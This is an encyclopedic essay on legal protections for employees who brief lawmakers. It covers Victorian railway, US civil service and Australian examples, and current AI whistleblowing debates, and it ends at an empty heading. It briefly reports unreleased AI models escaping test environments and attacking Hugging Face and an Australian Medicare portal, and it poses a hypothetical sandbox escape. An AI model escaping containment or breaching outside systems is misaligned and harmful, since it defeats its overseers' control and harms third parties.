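# Protections for employees who brief legislatures on technology risks

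## What it means to brief a legislature, and what employees risk

Protections for employees who brief legislatures are the rules and practices that stop an employer from punishing workers for telling lawmakers what they know. A briefing is information or expert judgement that someone gives to lawmakers or their staff, usually informally and not under oath. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of equity, legal threats or other harm that an employer imposes because someone gave information. Legislatures have encountered this problem in many industries, in cases involving a railway stationmaster in Victorian Britain, American civil servants, nuclear and aerospace engineers, former staff of social media companies and, since 2024, employees of companies that develop artificial intelligence.

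Lawmakers want to hear from these employees because they often see things that outsiders cannot. Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that often only the people who helped create an AI model can identify its risks. These people are also paid by the company they would be talking about.

### How information reaches lawmakers

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members of the United States Congress and their staff, describes informal contacts and voluntary briefings as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. In a company briefing, a firm sends people to explain its product or an incident, often in private. In an informal talk, one employee meets or calls a committee staffer, who may draft the questions for a hearing or the text of a bill. The talk may leave no record, which helps keep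 it from the employer but gives the employee little evidence if she later has to prove it took place.

Lying can be a crime even in an informal talk. Federal law prohibits knowingly making a false statement in an investigation or review authorised by a committee, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service reads the statute as apparently covering interviews with committee staff. Perjury is a separate offence that requires an oath.

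Testimony is evidence that a formal witness gives to a committee, in public or in private. Most witnesses testify by invitation. Hearings can be hostile. When Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, the chairman told him that he could join "the cleanup crew or the cover-up crew", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). A House committee must hear evidence in private if a majority decides that it may tend to "defame, degrade, or incriminate" someone. A majority can later vote to release that testimony, so a witness who testifies in private has no guarantee that it will stay private.

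If an invitation fails, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or to hand over documents. Some witnesses welcome a "friendly" subpoena because it lets them tell their employer that they had no choice. It also gives them a better answer to a claim that they broke a confidentiality agreement, because a private contract does not ordinarily excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena. The subpoena power belongs to committees and subcommittees rather than to individual members, and in practice the majority party controls it. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that this control passes to the Democrats in both chambers on 3 January 2027.

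Committees also question people outside hearings. A deposition is private questioning under oath, which a committee can compel by subpoena. In the Congress of 2025 and 2026, the House let every standing committee except Rules take depositions. Committee lawyers may ask the questions with no member present, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that the privacy may produce more candid answers than a public hearing. A transcribed interview seems much the same to the witness, but it is usually voluntary.

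The terms for speaking to a legislature are imprecise. Two days before his Senate appearance, Huang spent nearly 12 hours in a closed session with the leaders of two House committees, who wanted to know how advanced chips had reached China. Nvidia called the session a "transcribed interview" in a statement in Republic World's *Nvidia Claims 'Open Engagement' with US Congress After Huang's Testimony*. But Huang answered under oath, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

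### Who chooses the speaker

Company briefings are of limited use to an employee with something to say, mainly because the company normally decides who gives them. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on a new generation of models with strong hacking abilities. They did so in separate classified sessions on the same day. Anthropic had held its model, Mythos Preview, back from public release, and OpenAI was releasing its own, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers. In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, a committee aide described the sessions as "proactive engagement with these companies". OpenAI said that it had held several such briefings in Congress that week, and Anthropic said that it gave them regularly. Both firms were describing a corporate activity in which the speakers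 represented their company.

Anthropic came back in May to brief the committee's members. Logan Graham, from the team that probes new models for dangerous abilities, and Josh Tilstra, from the national security policy team, led the session, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. The members watched a live demonstration of Mythos working through software vulnerabilities, and they surely learned more from it than they would have from a press release. But any Anthropic engineer who disagreed with the presentation would have needed another way to reach the members.

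Lawmakers, too, tend to turn to chief executives. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). In a letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office, other members urged the Speaker to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies.

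Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues had also sent Altman a long list of questions, including whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casar and other Democrats wrote again two months later. They cited *The New York Times* for the claim that two employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The August reply, they said, did not mention those warnings. If their account is right, the lawmakers asked the company the right question but still needed its employees to get the answer.

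### What an employee risks

Employment in nearly every American state is "at will", which means the employer may end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. A dismissed engineer therefore has to find a particular law that forbade her dismissal. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an AI company's employee who confidentially reported alarming test results to a government agency would have any legal recourse if the company fired her. California has since passed a statute that applies to the largest developers, but it does not cover every danger or everyone an employee might tell.

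Motive is hard to prove even where a law applies. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their dealings with outsiders. According to Constantin, the company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never given confidential information to outsiders. One of them says he heard that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by whistleblower advocates). The outsiders were safety researchers, not lawmakers, but an employee thinking of contacting a committee would have to expect the same argument about why she lost her job.

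Dismissed employees can lose equity as well as their salary. Technology companies pay partly in shares or options that vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments, commonly over four years. Someone who leaves early forfeits whatever has not vested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's exit agreements put vested equity at risk too, nearly $2 million of it in one researcher's case.

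Employees who brief a legislature also risk being sued. Workers at AI companies commonly sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal confidential information, and some have signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even when it is based on public facts. Before a Senate hearing with former technology employees in September 2024, Axios stated that non-disclosure agreements do not stop employees from giving information to Congress. Bullock and Arnold are more cautious. They see "some chance" that a court would refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, and they point out that the threat of a suit can silence people even if the company would lose.

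Many AI researchers in the United States hold work visas that depend on their employer. A worker on the common H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country, so she can't take a dispute with her employer as slowly as a citizen can.

Exclusion from the industry is the hardest of these harms to prove, because managers don't have to record why they turned down an applicant. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a specialist known for talking to outsiders may not hear back from any of them.

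### Briefing and whistleblowing

Whistleblowing means reporting a specific wrong or danger. A briefing can do that, but it can also consist of facts, forecasts and judgement that accuse nobody. When Anthropic briefed the House committee in May, the discussion included computing power, competition with China and the exposure of water systems, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). Anthropic's representatives could discuss these subjects safely because the company had sent them. An employee who offered the same material without permission would not be reporting wrongdoing, so they would probably have no protection.

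Whistleblower laws give workers a claim against retaliation only for a protected disclosure, meaning a report whose content, recipient and manner all meet the law's conditions. Many of these laws require the worker to report a breach of law. Others are broader but still require a definite hazard. Bullock and Arnold note that federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger, and that railway workers can report hazardous safety conditions.

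New technology fits the categories badly. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster. When the music-sharing service started in 1999, nobody could be sure whether its practices were illegal, and the courts were still settling the status of its successors in 2005. Narrow categories do have a purpose, since a law that protected any disclosure could let a disgruntled employee carry trade secrets to a competitor. But lawmakers deciding whether to regulate often need a forecast more than an accusation.

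### The engineer and her listeners

Suppose a safety engineer in California works for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. During a test, an unreleased model gets out of its closed environment and reaches the internet. Her team shuts it down. Nobody outside the company is harmed, and no law has been broken. The Hugging Face incident began in a similar way, but the victim detected the attack and announced it. In the engineer's case, lawmakers won't learn what happened unless someone inside the company tells them.

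An employee briefing a legislature might state a fact (a model escaped), a forecast (she expects its successor to escape too) and a professional judgement (she thinks the company's monitoring is too weak). A whistleblower law that covers dangers might protect her for stating the fact but not the forecast, although she would naturally say both in one conversation.

Her choice of listener affects both what the listener can do and whether the law protects her. A member of Congress can raise the matter publicly but cannot issue a subpoena alone. A committee staffer can arrange an interview or ask the chair for a subpoena, but a law that protects disclosures to "members" may not clearly cover staff. A state legislator can change the California law that governs her job but may not count as a recipient under a federal statute. A city councillor may be the easiest of the four to reach but the least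 likely to be listed as a recipient in any statute.

### Four forms of protection

A legislature can control who is in the room. The House's deposition rules let a witness bring her own lawyers, and the House Oversight Committee's rules keep out observers and other people's lawyers. At Huang's closed session, his staff and lawyers sat with him. That is normal for a chief executive, but in the same setting the engineer would be speaking in front of people who could end her career. Keeping those people out would not prevent pressure before the session. According to a congressman quoted by WXXI News, Huang testified that the White House had given him guidance that included a reminder to be "thoughtful".

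A legislature can also punish the reprisal as an offence against itself, though punishing the employer does not give the employee her job back. Each house of Congress has an inherent contempt power to arrest and detain people who obstruct its work, but neither appears to have used it since the 1930s, according to the Congressional Research Service. Obstructing a congressional inquiry is also a crime, but the executive branch decides whether to prosecute. The statute refers to an inquiry that is already under way, so it may not cover an engineer who volunteers a warning before one begins.

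Under a whistleblower law, an engineer who is punished for briefing a legislature can bring an employment claim for remedies such as reinstatement and lost pay. Some of these laws use a contributing-factor test, which requires her to show only that her disclosure played some part in the employer's decision. This makes motive easier to prove, but it doesn't help if the law does not cover her disclosure. If she is on a visa, it may also run out long before she receives any money.

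Finally, the law can stop companies from enforcing contract clauses that bar an employee from speaking to lawmakers. This removes the threat of a suit for breach of contract, but the employer can still dismiss her unless another rule forbids it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill still pending in November 2026 according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), would bar contracts from waiving the rights that the bill creates. If the engineer's forecast falls outside those rights, her non-disclosure agreement may still cover it.

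## The Cambrian Railways case and parliaments that punish reprisals

In April 1892 the House of Commons called three directors and the former manager of Cambrian Railways, a Welsh company, to account for dismissing a stationmaster, John Hood, after he gave evidence to a Commons committee. The House treated the dismissal as a breach of its privileges, the special rights it needs to do its work. Breach of privilege is closely related to contempt of parliament, which is conduct that obstructs a legislature or its witnesses and that the legislature may itself punish. The case also led to a statute protecting witnesses, which is still in force.

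### A stationmaster contradicts his manager

The committee was investigating railway workers' hours on duty. Its chairman, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, was also the minister responsible for railways. In 1891 it questioned more than 30 railway workers, most of whom contradicted their own directors. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, committee member Sir George Trevelyan said that some Cambrian Railways men had for years worked the signals for 36 hours at a stretch.

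Hood, who earned £70 a year, had once signed a petition supporting a porter, James Humphreys, and the company had suspended Hood for a fortnight. But its manager, John Conacher, told the committee that nobody had punished Hood for signing. Hood asked to come to London to contradict him, and did so on 16 July 1891. He also said that Humphreys had once worked 44 hours without a break, and that rotten sleepers under the track had caused an accident in 1887. The committee thought so little of this evidence that it hardly questioned him.

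Conacher took it more seriously. The day before Hood gave evidence, Conacher wrote to another railway company for the papers on a two-year-old dispute about a hamper and one shilling and sevenpence. Three weeks later the directors dismissed Hood without telling him why. According to Welsh Newspapers' *Railway Servants' Hours*, Hood later told the committee "with considerable emotion" that he had had to give up his keys.

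Hood asked the company to hear his case. On 30 September Conacher and three directors, one of them the Conservative member of Parliament John William Maclure, met him at Crewe. They told him that he had not been dismissed for his evidence, then demanded that he justify it. The shorthand writer noted that three or four of them sometimes talked at once. Hood ended by saying that he very much regretted going before the committee.

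The company had a case against Hood. After he gave evidence, it checked its records and found a pay sheet with his initials showing that another man had worked one of Humphreys' nights. A third man had apparently signed for the money. The directors decided that Hood had falsified the sheet, though he wrote to the committee that he had never made out a false one. A government inspector had also blamed the 1887 accident on Humphreys' negligence rather than on the track. Hood may well have been wrong about some things, but the irregularities were several years old, and the company looked into them only after he testified.

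### What the Commons did for Hood

In February 1892 the railway workers' union complained that companies had dismissed several of the committee's witnesses. The committee looked into four cases and found no substance in three of them. In its special report, printed in Hansard, it found that the directors had dismissed Hood "mainly in consequence of charges arising out of the evidence" he gave, and that the meeting at Crewe was likely to deter other railway workers from giving evidence. The committee offered no opinion on whether Hood deserved to lose his job.

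Hicks Beach stressed the words "charges arising out of". He doubted that the House could punish a company for dismissing a man over misconduct that his own evidence had revealed. He rested the case on the censure at Crewe, which he thought was a clear breach of privilege. This was a strange result for Hood, who had lost his living through the dismissal.

On 7 April Maclure stood in his place in the chamber and the other three stood at the bar, the barrier where the House receives outsiders. Maclure read out an apology, saying they had never meant to deter anyone. When a member tried to ask whether they would take Hood back, the Speaker ruled the question out of order.

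T. P. O'Connor, an Irish nationalist, then moved that the House should not consider the contempt purged until the company had reinstated Hood or compensated him, arguing that a verbal rebuke would leave any company free to dismiss any witness. Sir William Harcourt, a senior Liberal, was quite sure that the directors had dismissed Hood because of his evidence, but he opposed the amendment because the House had no legal power to enforce it. The House had not tried to fine anyone for more than 200 years. It could send the men to prison, as several members wanted. It had a precedent of sorts from 1728, when it ordered the governor of the Fleet prison into custody after he put an inmate in irons for giving evidence about jails. Harcourt thought that the House had always come to regret such measures. The *Manawatu Herald*, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in "Question of Privilege In House of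 Commons" that William Gladstone, the Liberal leader, did not want the House to come between directors and an employee they did not trust.

O'Connor's amendment failed by 274 votes to 159, and the House then resolved by 349 to 70 that the four men had breached its privileges. After midnight the Speaker formally admonished them. He told them that they had intimidated a witness and that the House would punish a repetition severely.

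By that time Hood had found work as an agent for a political party, though one member said the job might not last beyond the coming general election. Arthur Balfour, who led the Commons for the government, refused to compensate him, saying that he knew of no precedent and did not think it convenient to make one, according to Hansard. In May, members of the House collected £200 of their own money for Hood, according to the Auckland Star's *An Unjust Sentence*. This was nearly three years' pay. The railway does not appear to have taken him back.

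### The 1892 Act

Robert Yerburgh, a Conservative who introduced one of two bills on the subject, said that workers had come to distrust Parliament's power to protect its witnesses (Hansard). Lord Herschell, who took the combined bill through the House of Lords, said that summoning offenders to the bar of the House was not an adequate remedy (Hansard, 24 June). The new law therefore gave the ordinary courts the job of punishing offenders.

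The *Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892* covers inquiries by royal commissions, by committees of either House and by bodies acting under a statute, whether or not the witness is under oath. It excludes courts of justice, which have their own powers. Anyone who threatens, punishes or injures a person for having given evidence to such an inquiry commits an offence. The maximum penalty is £100 or three months in prison. After a conviction, the court may also order the offender to compensate the witness for the loss of a job, wages or status, which would have helped Hood more than a rebuke. The witness can recover that money like any other court debt.

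The Act withholds this protection if the witness gave the evidence in bad faith, a phrase it does not define. A witness who knowingly lied would presumably lose the protection, whereas one who sincerely believed the sleepers were rotten would not. An earlier draft would have required the accused employer to show bad faith. Lord Morris objected to placing the burden of proof on the employer, and Herschell took out the words "it is shown".

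Herschell also made a more important change to the wording. The draft made it an offence to punish someone "in respect of the nature, quality, and character" of the evidence, and another judge feared this would stop an employer from dismissing a worker who admitted misconduct while testifying. Herschell replaced the phrase with "on account of" the evidence. He explained in Hansard that an employer could still dismiss a witness for an act the evidence had disclosed, if the act was a good enough reason. The Cambrian directors said they had done exactly this. Walter McLaren, who had sat on the railway committee, believed Hood's case would have ended very differently if the law had existed then. That seems doubtful, although Conacher's letter about the hamper could have helped a prosecutor.

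The Act also applies only after someone has given evidence. The bill had made it an offence to hinder a witness beforehand, but Charles Fenwick, a Liberal member, feared that this would criminalise trade unionists who urged their members to boycott an inquiry. The government offered to limit the offence to threats and intimidation, and MPs then argued about what intimidation meant, as Hansard for 14 June records. The Act omits the offence, so an employer who warns an engineer before a hearing not to speak to a committee has probably not broken the law it created.

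Nobody seems to have published a count of prosecutions under the law, so it is hard to tell how often it has been used. Hansard's index page for the *Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act* lists mentions in debate only in 1892, 1900 and 1906, though a magistrates' court could have heard a case without any member bringing it up. Parliament voted in 2003 to amend the section that creates the offence, but an official copy of the *Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892* from May 2023 shows that the change had still not come into force. None of this suggests that employers worry about the law.

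It is unclear whether the Commons could do more today than it did in 1892. A joint committee of both Houses concluded in 1999 that the power to fine outsiders for contempt had lapsed and that the power to imprison them was unenforceable. Another joint committee disagreed in 2013. *Written evidence of Professor Tom Hickman QC and Harry Balfour-Lynn (SCC0031)*, submitted to the Commons, argues that both powers have ceased to exist and that only an Act of Parliament could restore them. Even if this is right, the House can still admonish an employer, as it did Hood's.

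### Australian, Swiss and British rules today

Section 12 of the Parliament of Australia's *Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987* fills the gap that Fenwick's objection left in the British law. It forbids anyone to use threats, bribes or other improper means to influence evidence "given or to be given" to a House or a committee. It also forbids anyone to penalise a person, or deprive them of a benefit, because of evidence they have given or propose to give. Both rules apply regardless of who employs the witness. An individual who breaks them faces up to six months in prison or a fine of 50 penalty units, and a company faces a fine of 250 units, which at the 2025 rate of A$330 a unit was a maximum of A$82,500. Section 12 does not itself provide compensation for the witness, so in that respect it is weaker than the Act of 1892.

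Switzerland protects a narrower group. Under Article 156 of its Parliament Act, people in the service of the Confederation must not suffer any disadvantage because of truthful statements to a parliamentary committee. Nobody may open proceedings against them over such statements without first consulting the committee, which lets the committee object before the harm occurs. Because the statement must be true, an honest mistake might not qualify. The article doesn't protect an engineer at a private company unless she carries out public duties for the Confederation.

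The British rule on members of Parliament is part of employment law rather than parliamentary privilege. Since 2014, members of the House of Commons have been on the list of people to whom a worker can make a protected disclosure. The worker can write or talk to a member even when no inquiry is under way. If her employer retaliates, she can bring a claim to an employment tribunal herself, and a contract clause that forbids the disclosure has no effect. The requirements for what she discloses are harder to meet. She must reasonably believe that her information tends to show a listed kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety. She must also reasonably believe that it is substantially true and that it falls within a field that the list assigns to one of its regulators or other bodies.

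| Rule | Private employees | Informal briefings | Evidence sent before a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Act of 1892 | Yes | No | Probably, once the inquiry has received it |
| Australia, section 12 | Yes | No, unless the briefing counts as evidence to a committee | Yes, including evidence not yet given |
| Switzerland, article 156 | Only those with federal duties | Probably not, unless made to a committee | Probably, if it goes to a committee |
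| British disclosures to members of Parliament | Yes | Yes, if the content qualifies | Yes, if the content qualifies and it goes to a member |

The British disclosure rule is the only one of the four that clearly covers informal conversations, and the only one that depends on what the worker's information is about. The safety engineer's report of an escaped model might qualify, since she could argue that the model endangered people, but it would be harder to argue that her forecast and her opinion of the company's monitoring qualify. Section 12 would cover all of this if she submitted it as written evidence to an Australian committee.

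### OpenAI's evidence in Australia

Section 12 applied to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. A parliamentary inquiry into AI then called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, as reported in AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

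Sam Altman declined. OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Anthropic's witnesses included Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, who said the company had looked for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. Executives from Microsoft and Google also attended. The committee had 12 Labor, Liberal and independent members from both houses, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

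Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. So for several weeks Australia depended on a few people inside an American company to tell it about the breach of its health system's data.

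Kwon gave his evidence in public. It is unclear whether the committee also heard anyone from OpenAI in private. Australian committees can take evidence that way, and disclosing it without permission is an offence, so a private session might leave little public trace.

If a junior OpenAI employee in Sydney had sent the committee her own account of the delay, and OpenAI had dismissed her because of what she wrote, the company would have committed an offence, and the manager who made the decision might have too. She would not have needed to show that the company had broken any law or even done anything wrong. The prospect of prison could deter that manager. The fine would matter little to the company, because the maximum at the 2025 rate equals about three hours of what OpenAI said it was spending on its review of possible incidents.

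She would have much less protection if she had telephoned a senator instead, because a conversation with one member is not obviously evidence "before a House or a committee". Her protection would also be weaker if she worked in San Francisco, where OpenAI makes most of its decisions. Australian criminal law does not ordinarily apply to a dismissal that takes place entirely in California, and an Australian committee can do little to an American manager who stays in the United States.

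### Who decides to act

Hood's evidence shows why a committee that wants frank answers has good reason to protect witnesses for everything they tell it. He came to London mainly to correct a statement about himself, but he also discussed the hours and the sleepers. A modern whistleblower law might protect him for mentioning those but not for contradicting his manager.

This protection is weak because someone else usually has to act on the witness's behalf. In 1892 the union had to complain before the committee investigated, and by then Hood had been out of his job for six months. The House then had to decide what to do about one of its own members, Maclure, who belonged to the governing party. The minister who moved the resolution spent much of his speech explaining that the directors had acted honestly, and even members who voted with him complained about this. An Australian committee might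 also hesitate, because the government is keen for American AI companies to invest in the country.

Prosecutors are further from party politics, but they have other cases and may see a dismissal as a matter for employment lawyers. American obstruction law has the same drawback. The Act of 1892 is a little better because English law generally allows private prosecutions, so a dismissed witness need not wait for the state to act. She would have to pay for the case, though, and prove beyond reasonable doubt that she lost her job because of her evidence. Conacher left a letter dated the day before the hearing, but most managers would be more careful not to leave such evidence.

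## United States civil servants who inform Congress

Civil servants in the United States have had a legal right to inform Congress since 1912. The right covers any information, including forecasts and professional opinions as well as reports of crimes. The law that grants this right does not let officials sue if their department punishes them, but Congress has since passed other measures to protect them. An actuary, a radiation biologist and a police chief have all had reason to rely on those measures.

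### The gag orders and the Act of 1912

In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt prohibited federal employees from making disclosures to Congress without their supervisor's permission, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Happy birthday Lloyd-La Follette Act*. A 1906 order by Roosevelt seems narrower. It forbade employees, on penalty of dismissal, to seek higher pay or to influence other legislation in their own interest, except through the heads of their departments. In 1909 his successor, William Howard Taft, issued *Executive Order 1142*, which also forbade officials to "respond to any request for information" from Congress unless the head of their department authorised it.

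Members of Congress called these orders gag rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, later summarised their debates in a legal opinion, *Department of Health and Human Services Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004). Several members wanted to hear from railway mail clerks, who worked in dangerous conditions. Senator James Reed complained that employees could not supply information about public business even if Congress demanded it. But Senator Jonathan Bourne thought that letting employees bypass their superiors would destroy discipline in the postal service.

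Bourne's side lost, and Taft signed the Lloyd-La Follette Act in August 1912 as part of a Post Office spending bill. Congress re-enacted the provision in 1978 in nearly the same words. It is now title 5, section 7211 of the United States Code, *Employees' right to petition Congress* (2023), under which the right of employees "to furnish information to either House of Congress", or to a committee or member, "may not be interfered with or denied".

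This protection is much broader than a whistleblower law because the employee doesn't have to reveal wrongdoing or danger, and nobody in Congress needs to have asked her for the information. The main dispute about its scope concerns national security information. The Justice Department has argued that Congress cannot give junior officials a right to disclose such information without the permission of superiors who answer to the president. Fisher, a scholar of executive privilege, thinks this argument is faulty.

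The section specifies no consequences for interfering with the right. According to GAO, federal courts had by 2004 decided only that the section gives employees no right to sue and does not apply to government contractors.

### The spending rider and the Medicare actuary

Congress added a financial penalty in 1971. The Postmaster General, Winton Blount, had ordered postal employees to stop contacting Congress directly about postal business because he wanted the service to speak "with only one voice". He said it was hard to control the answers coming out of some 30,000 post offices. Representative William Ford thought the order broke the Act of 1912, so he attached a condition, called a rider, to a spending bill to block the order.

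The rider protected only postal workers until Congress extended it to the whole government for the 1998 fiscal year. It bars the use of federal money to pay any official who prevents, or attempts or threatens to prevent, another federal employee from communicating with a member or committee of Congress about her job or agency. A rider expires with the spending law that contains it, so Congress has to keep renewing this one, and was still doing so in 2024.

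The best-known test of the rider involved Richard Foster, the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance system for older Americans. In 2003 Congress was debating whether Medicare should pay for prescription drugs, and members and their staff asked Foster what the proposals would cost. In May his superior, Thomas Scully, rebuked him for giving enrolment figures to a senior Republican aide on the House Ways and Means Committee. In June Scully's assistant told Foster not to answer the committee's requests and warned that "the consequences of insubordination are extremely severe". Scully told a Democratic aide that he would dismiss Foster "so fast his head would spin" for giving Congress certain information.

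Foster left several requests unanswered, including one from the committee's Democratic staff for the total cost of the bill. Congress passed the bill assuming it would cost $400 billion over ten years. Less than two months after President George W. Bush signed it, the White House put the cost at $534 billion. Lawmakers from both parties said the law would not have passed in that form if they had known of Foster's higher estimates, according to HME News (2004).

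*Statement of Dara Corrigan* reported in July 2004 that the health department's inspector general had found that Scully made the threats but never carried them out, and that he had not committed a crime. Corrigan also said that Foster had "no legal authority to disclose information independently to Congress", because Scully had the final say over what Congress received.

Two months later, GAO accepted the inspector general's factual findings but concluded that the rider had made it unlawful to pay Scully's salary. It advised the department to recover the salary it had paid him from the first prohibition until his departure. HME News reported the amount as $84,933.

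Lawyers at the health department and the Justice Department had argued that applying the rider to Scully would be unconstitutional because it could force officials to reveal privileged information and would weaken the president's control over his subordinates. GAO replied that nobody had asked Foster for secrets or for advice he had given in confidence. The administration had published its Medicare plan in March 2003, so estimates he prepared later were not part of its private deliberations. GAO agreed that the president can choose who presents his official position to Congress, but Foster's questioners wanted estimates and technical help, which he was competent to give.

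In briefings generally, this distinction lets an official tell Congress what she knows without claiming to speak for her department. GAO also set limits on the rider. A department may require employees to report their contacts with Congress and may ask for its liaison staff to join the conversation. Whether a committee can exclude liaison staff and agency counsel is a separate question. The rider also doesn't require employees to answer questions, so a frightened employee can decline.

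The rider is weak because GAO can only recommend that a department recover the money. In Scully's case, the department's own lawyers had called the rider unconstitutional. When the opinion came out, the department's spokesman dismissed Democratic criticism of the drug law as politically motivated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Medicare Chief Should Repay Salary, Office Says*. Scully had also left the government the previous December, and Congress had already voted.

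### A scientist removed after a briefing

Foster kept his job, but Noelle Metting, a radiation biologist at the Department of Energy, lost hers after briefing congressional staff. The department disputed that the briefing was the reason. She had managed the department's research on low doses of radiation since 2000. By 2014 her superiors wanted to end the programme, while the House was considering a bill to continue it. That October, House and Senate staff asked her for the briefing.

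Metting's superiors saw the briefing as a chance to stop the bill. *U.S. Department of Energy Misconduct* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, includes their emails. Julie Carruthers, a senior adviser, wanted to let the Senate know "subtly yet firmly" that it did not need a bill of its own. Sharlene Weatherwax, who ran the biological research office, asked whether Metting's supervisor, Todd Anderson, should speak instead. Carruthers thought he "may be better at staying on message". On the morning of the briefing, Anderson told Metting to remove a slide about the use of her research in planning evacuations.

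Metting gave her account at a September 2016 hearing, published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Examining Misconduct and Intimidation of Scientists by Senior DOE Officials* (2017). The group had agreed that she would answer questions about science while Anderson and Carruthers dealt with budgets and policy. The congressional staff turned out to know the subject well, and she answered them fully. After they left, Anderson and Carruthers accused her of lobbying for her programme. In the heated argument that followed, she called their decision to end the programme "idiotic". She also questioned how managers had handled $16 million that Congress had set aside for research related to the Fukushima nuclear accident. Anderson took the programme away from her soon afterwards. In December 2014 he proposed removing her from the civil service, and the removal took effect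 in May 2015.

The department charged Metting with "insubordinate defiance of authority" and inappropriate workplace communication. Weatherwax, who had not attended the briefing, testified that several of the issues behind the removal had nothing to do with the briefing. She said that personnel staff and lawyers had reviewed the case before a "neutral third party" decided it. The third party was Steve Binkley, who ran another part of the same Office of Science. Anderson told committee staff that Metting had presented the research as something that should continue, which contradicted the office's position.

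The Republican staff report, published in December 2016, found that managers had retaliated against Metting for giving Congress "candid and complete information". Its best evidence was the removal notice, which, according to the report, cited her failure to keep to the approved talking points. The report also accused managers of breaking a law against lobbying by officials. This accusation is less convincing, because the law lets officials make requests to Congress about legislation through official channels.

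Democrats agreed that the department had treated Metting badly. Don Beyer, the senior Democrat on the oversight subcommittee, called its conduct "a bit overzealous" but did not think her actions at the briefing made her a whistleblower. He also complained that the Republicans had never formally interviewed her and that nobody had invited Democratic staff to the briefing.

The emails show that managers wanted to control what Congress heard, but not that they removed Metting because of what she said. The timing and the notice make her account plausible. Still, the department was entitled to defend its decision to close the programme. Telling Congress that research should continue, unlike answering scientists' questions about radiation, is close to the kind of recommendation that GAO thought a president could control.

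She appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, and the department settled just before the hearing. Thomas (2016) reports in *House Republicans Accuse DOE of Manipulating Briefing to Derail Radiation Research Legislation* that the department took her back, and by the time she testified she was working in its radiation protection office. Johnson (2016) pointed out at the hearing, in *Opening Statement*, that the terms are sealed. The House passed the bill twice, but the Senate never took it up and the programme closed. Because of the settlement, the Board never ruled on whether the department could remove a scientist for such a briefing.

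### The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989

Metting could appeal because the government needs a reason to remove a permanent civil servant. An employee who claims her removal was a reprisal can also use whistleblower law, but that law protects a narrower range of information than the Act of 1912.

Congress first prohibited reprisals against federal whistleblowers in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that her information shows a breach of law, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or waste, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Senate committee that handled the bill gave two examples to explain "specific". A nuclear engineer's allegation that a reactor had an inadequate cooling system would qualify, but a general complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency was doing too little for the environment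 would not.

Under the 1978 law, a whistleblower depended largely on the Special Counsel, an official who investigates reprisals, to take her case to the Board. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 let her take it there herself if the Special Counsel did not obtain a remedy for her. It also introduced the contributing-factor test, under which she must prove only that her disclosure contributed to the agency's action against her, not that it was a major reason for it. Once she meets this test, the agency must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The Board then considers how strong the agency's case against her was, how much reason officials had to retaliate and how the agency treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers.

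### The Park Police chief

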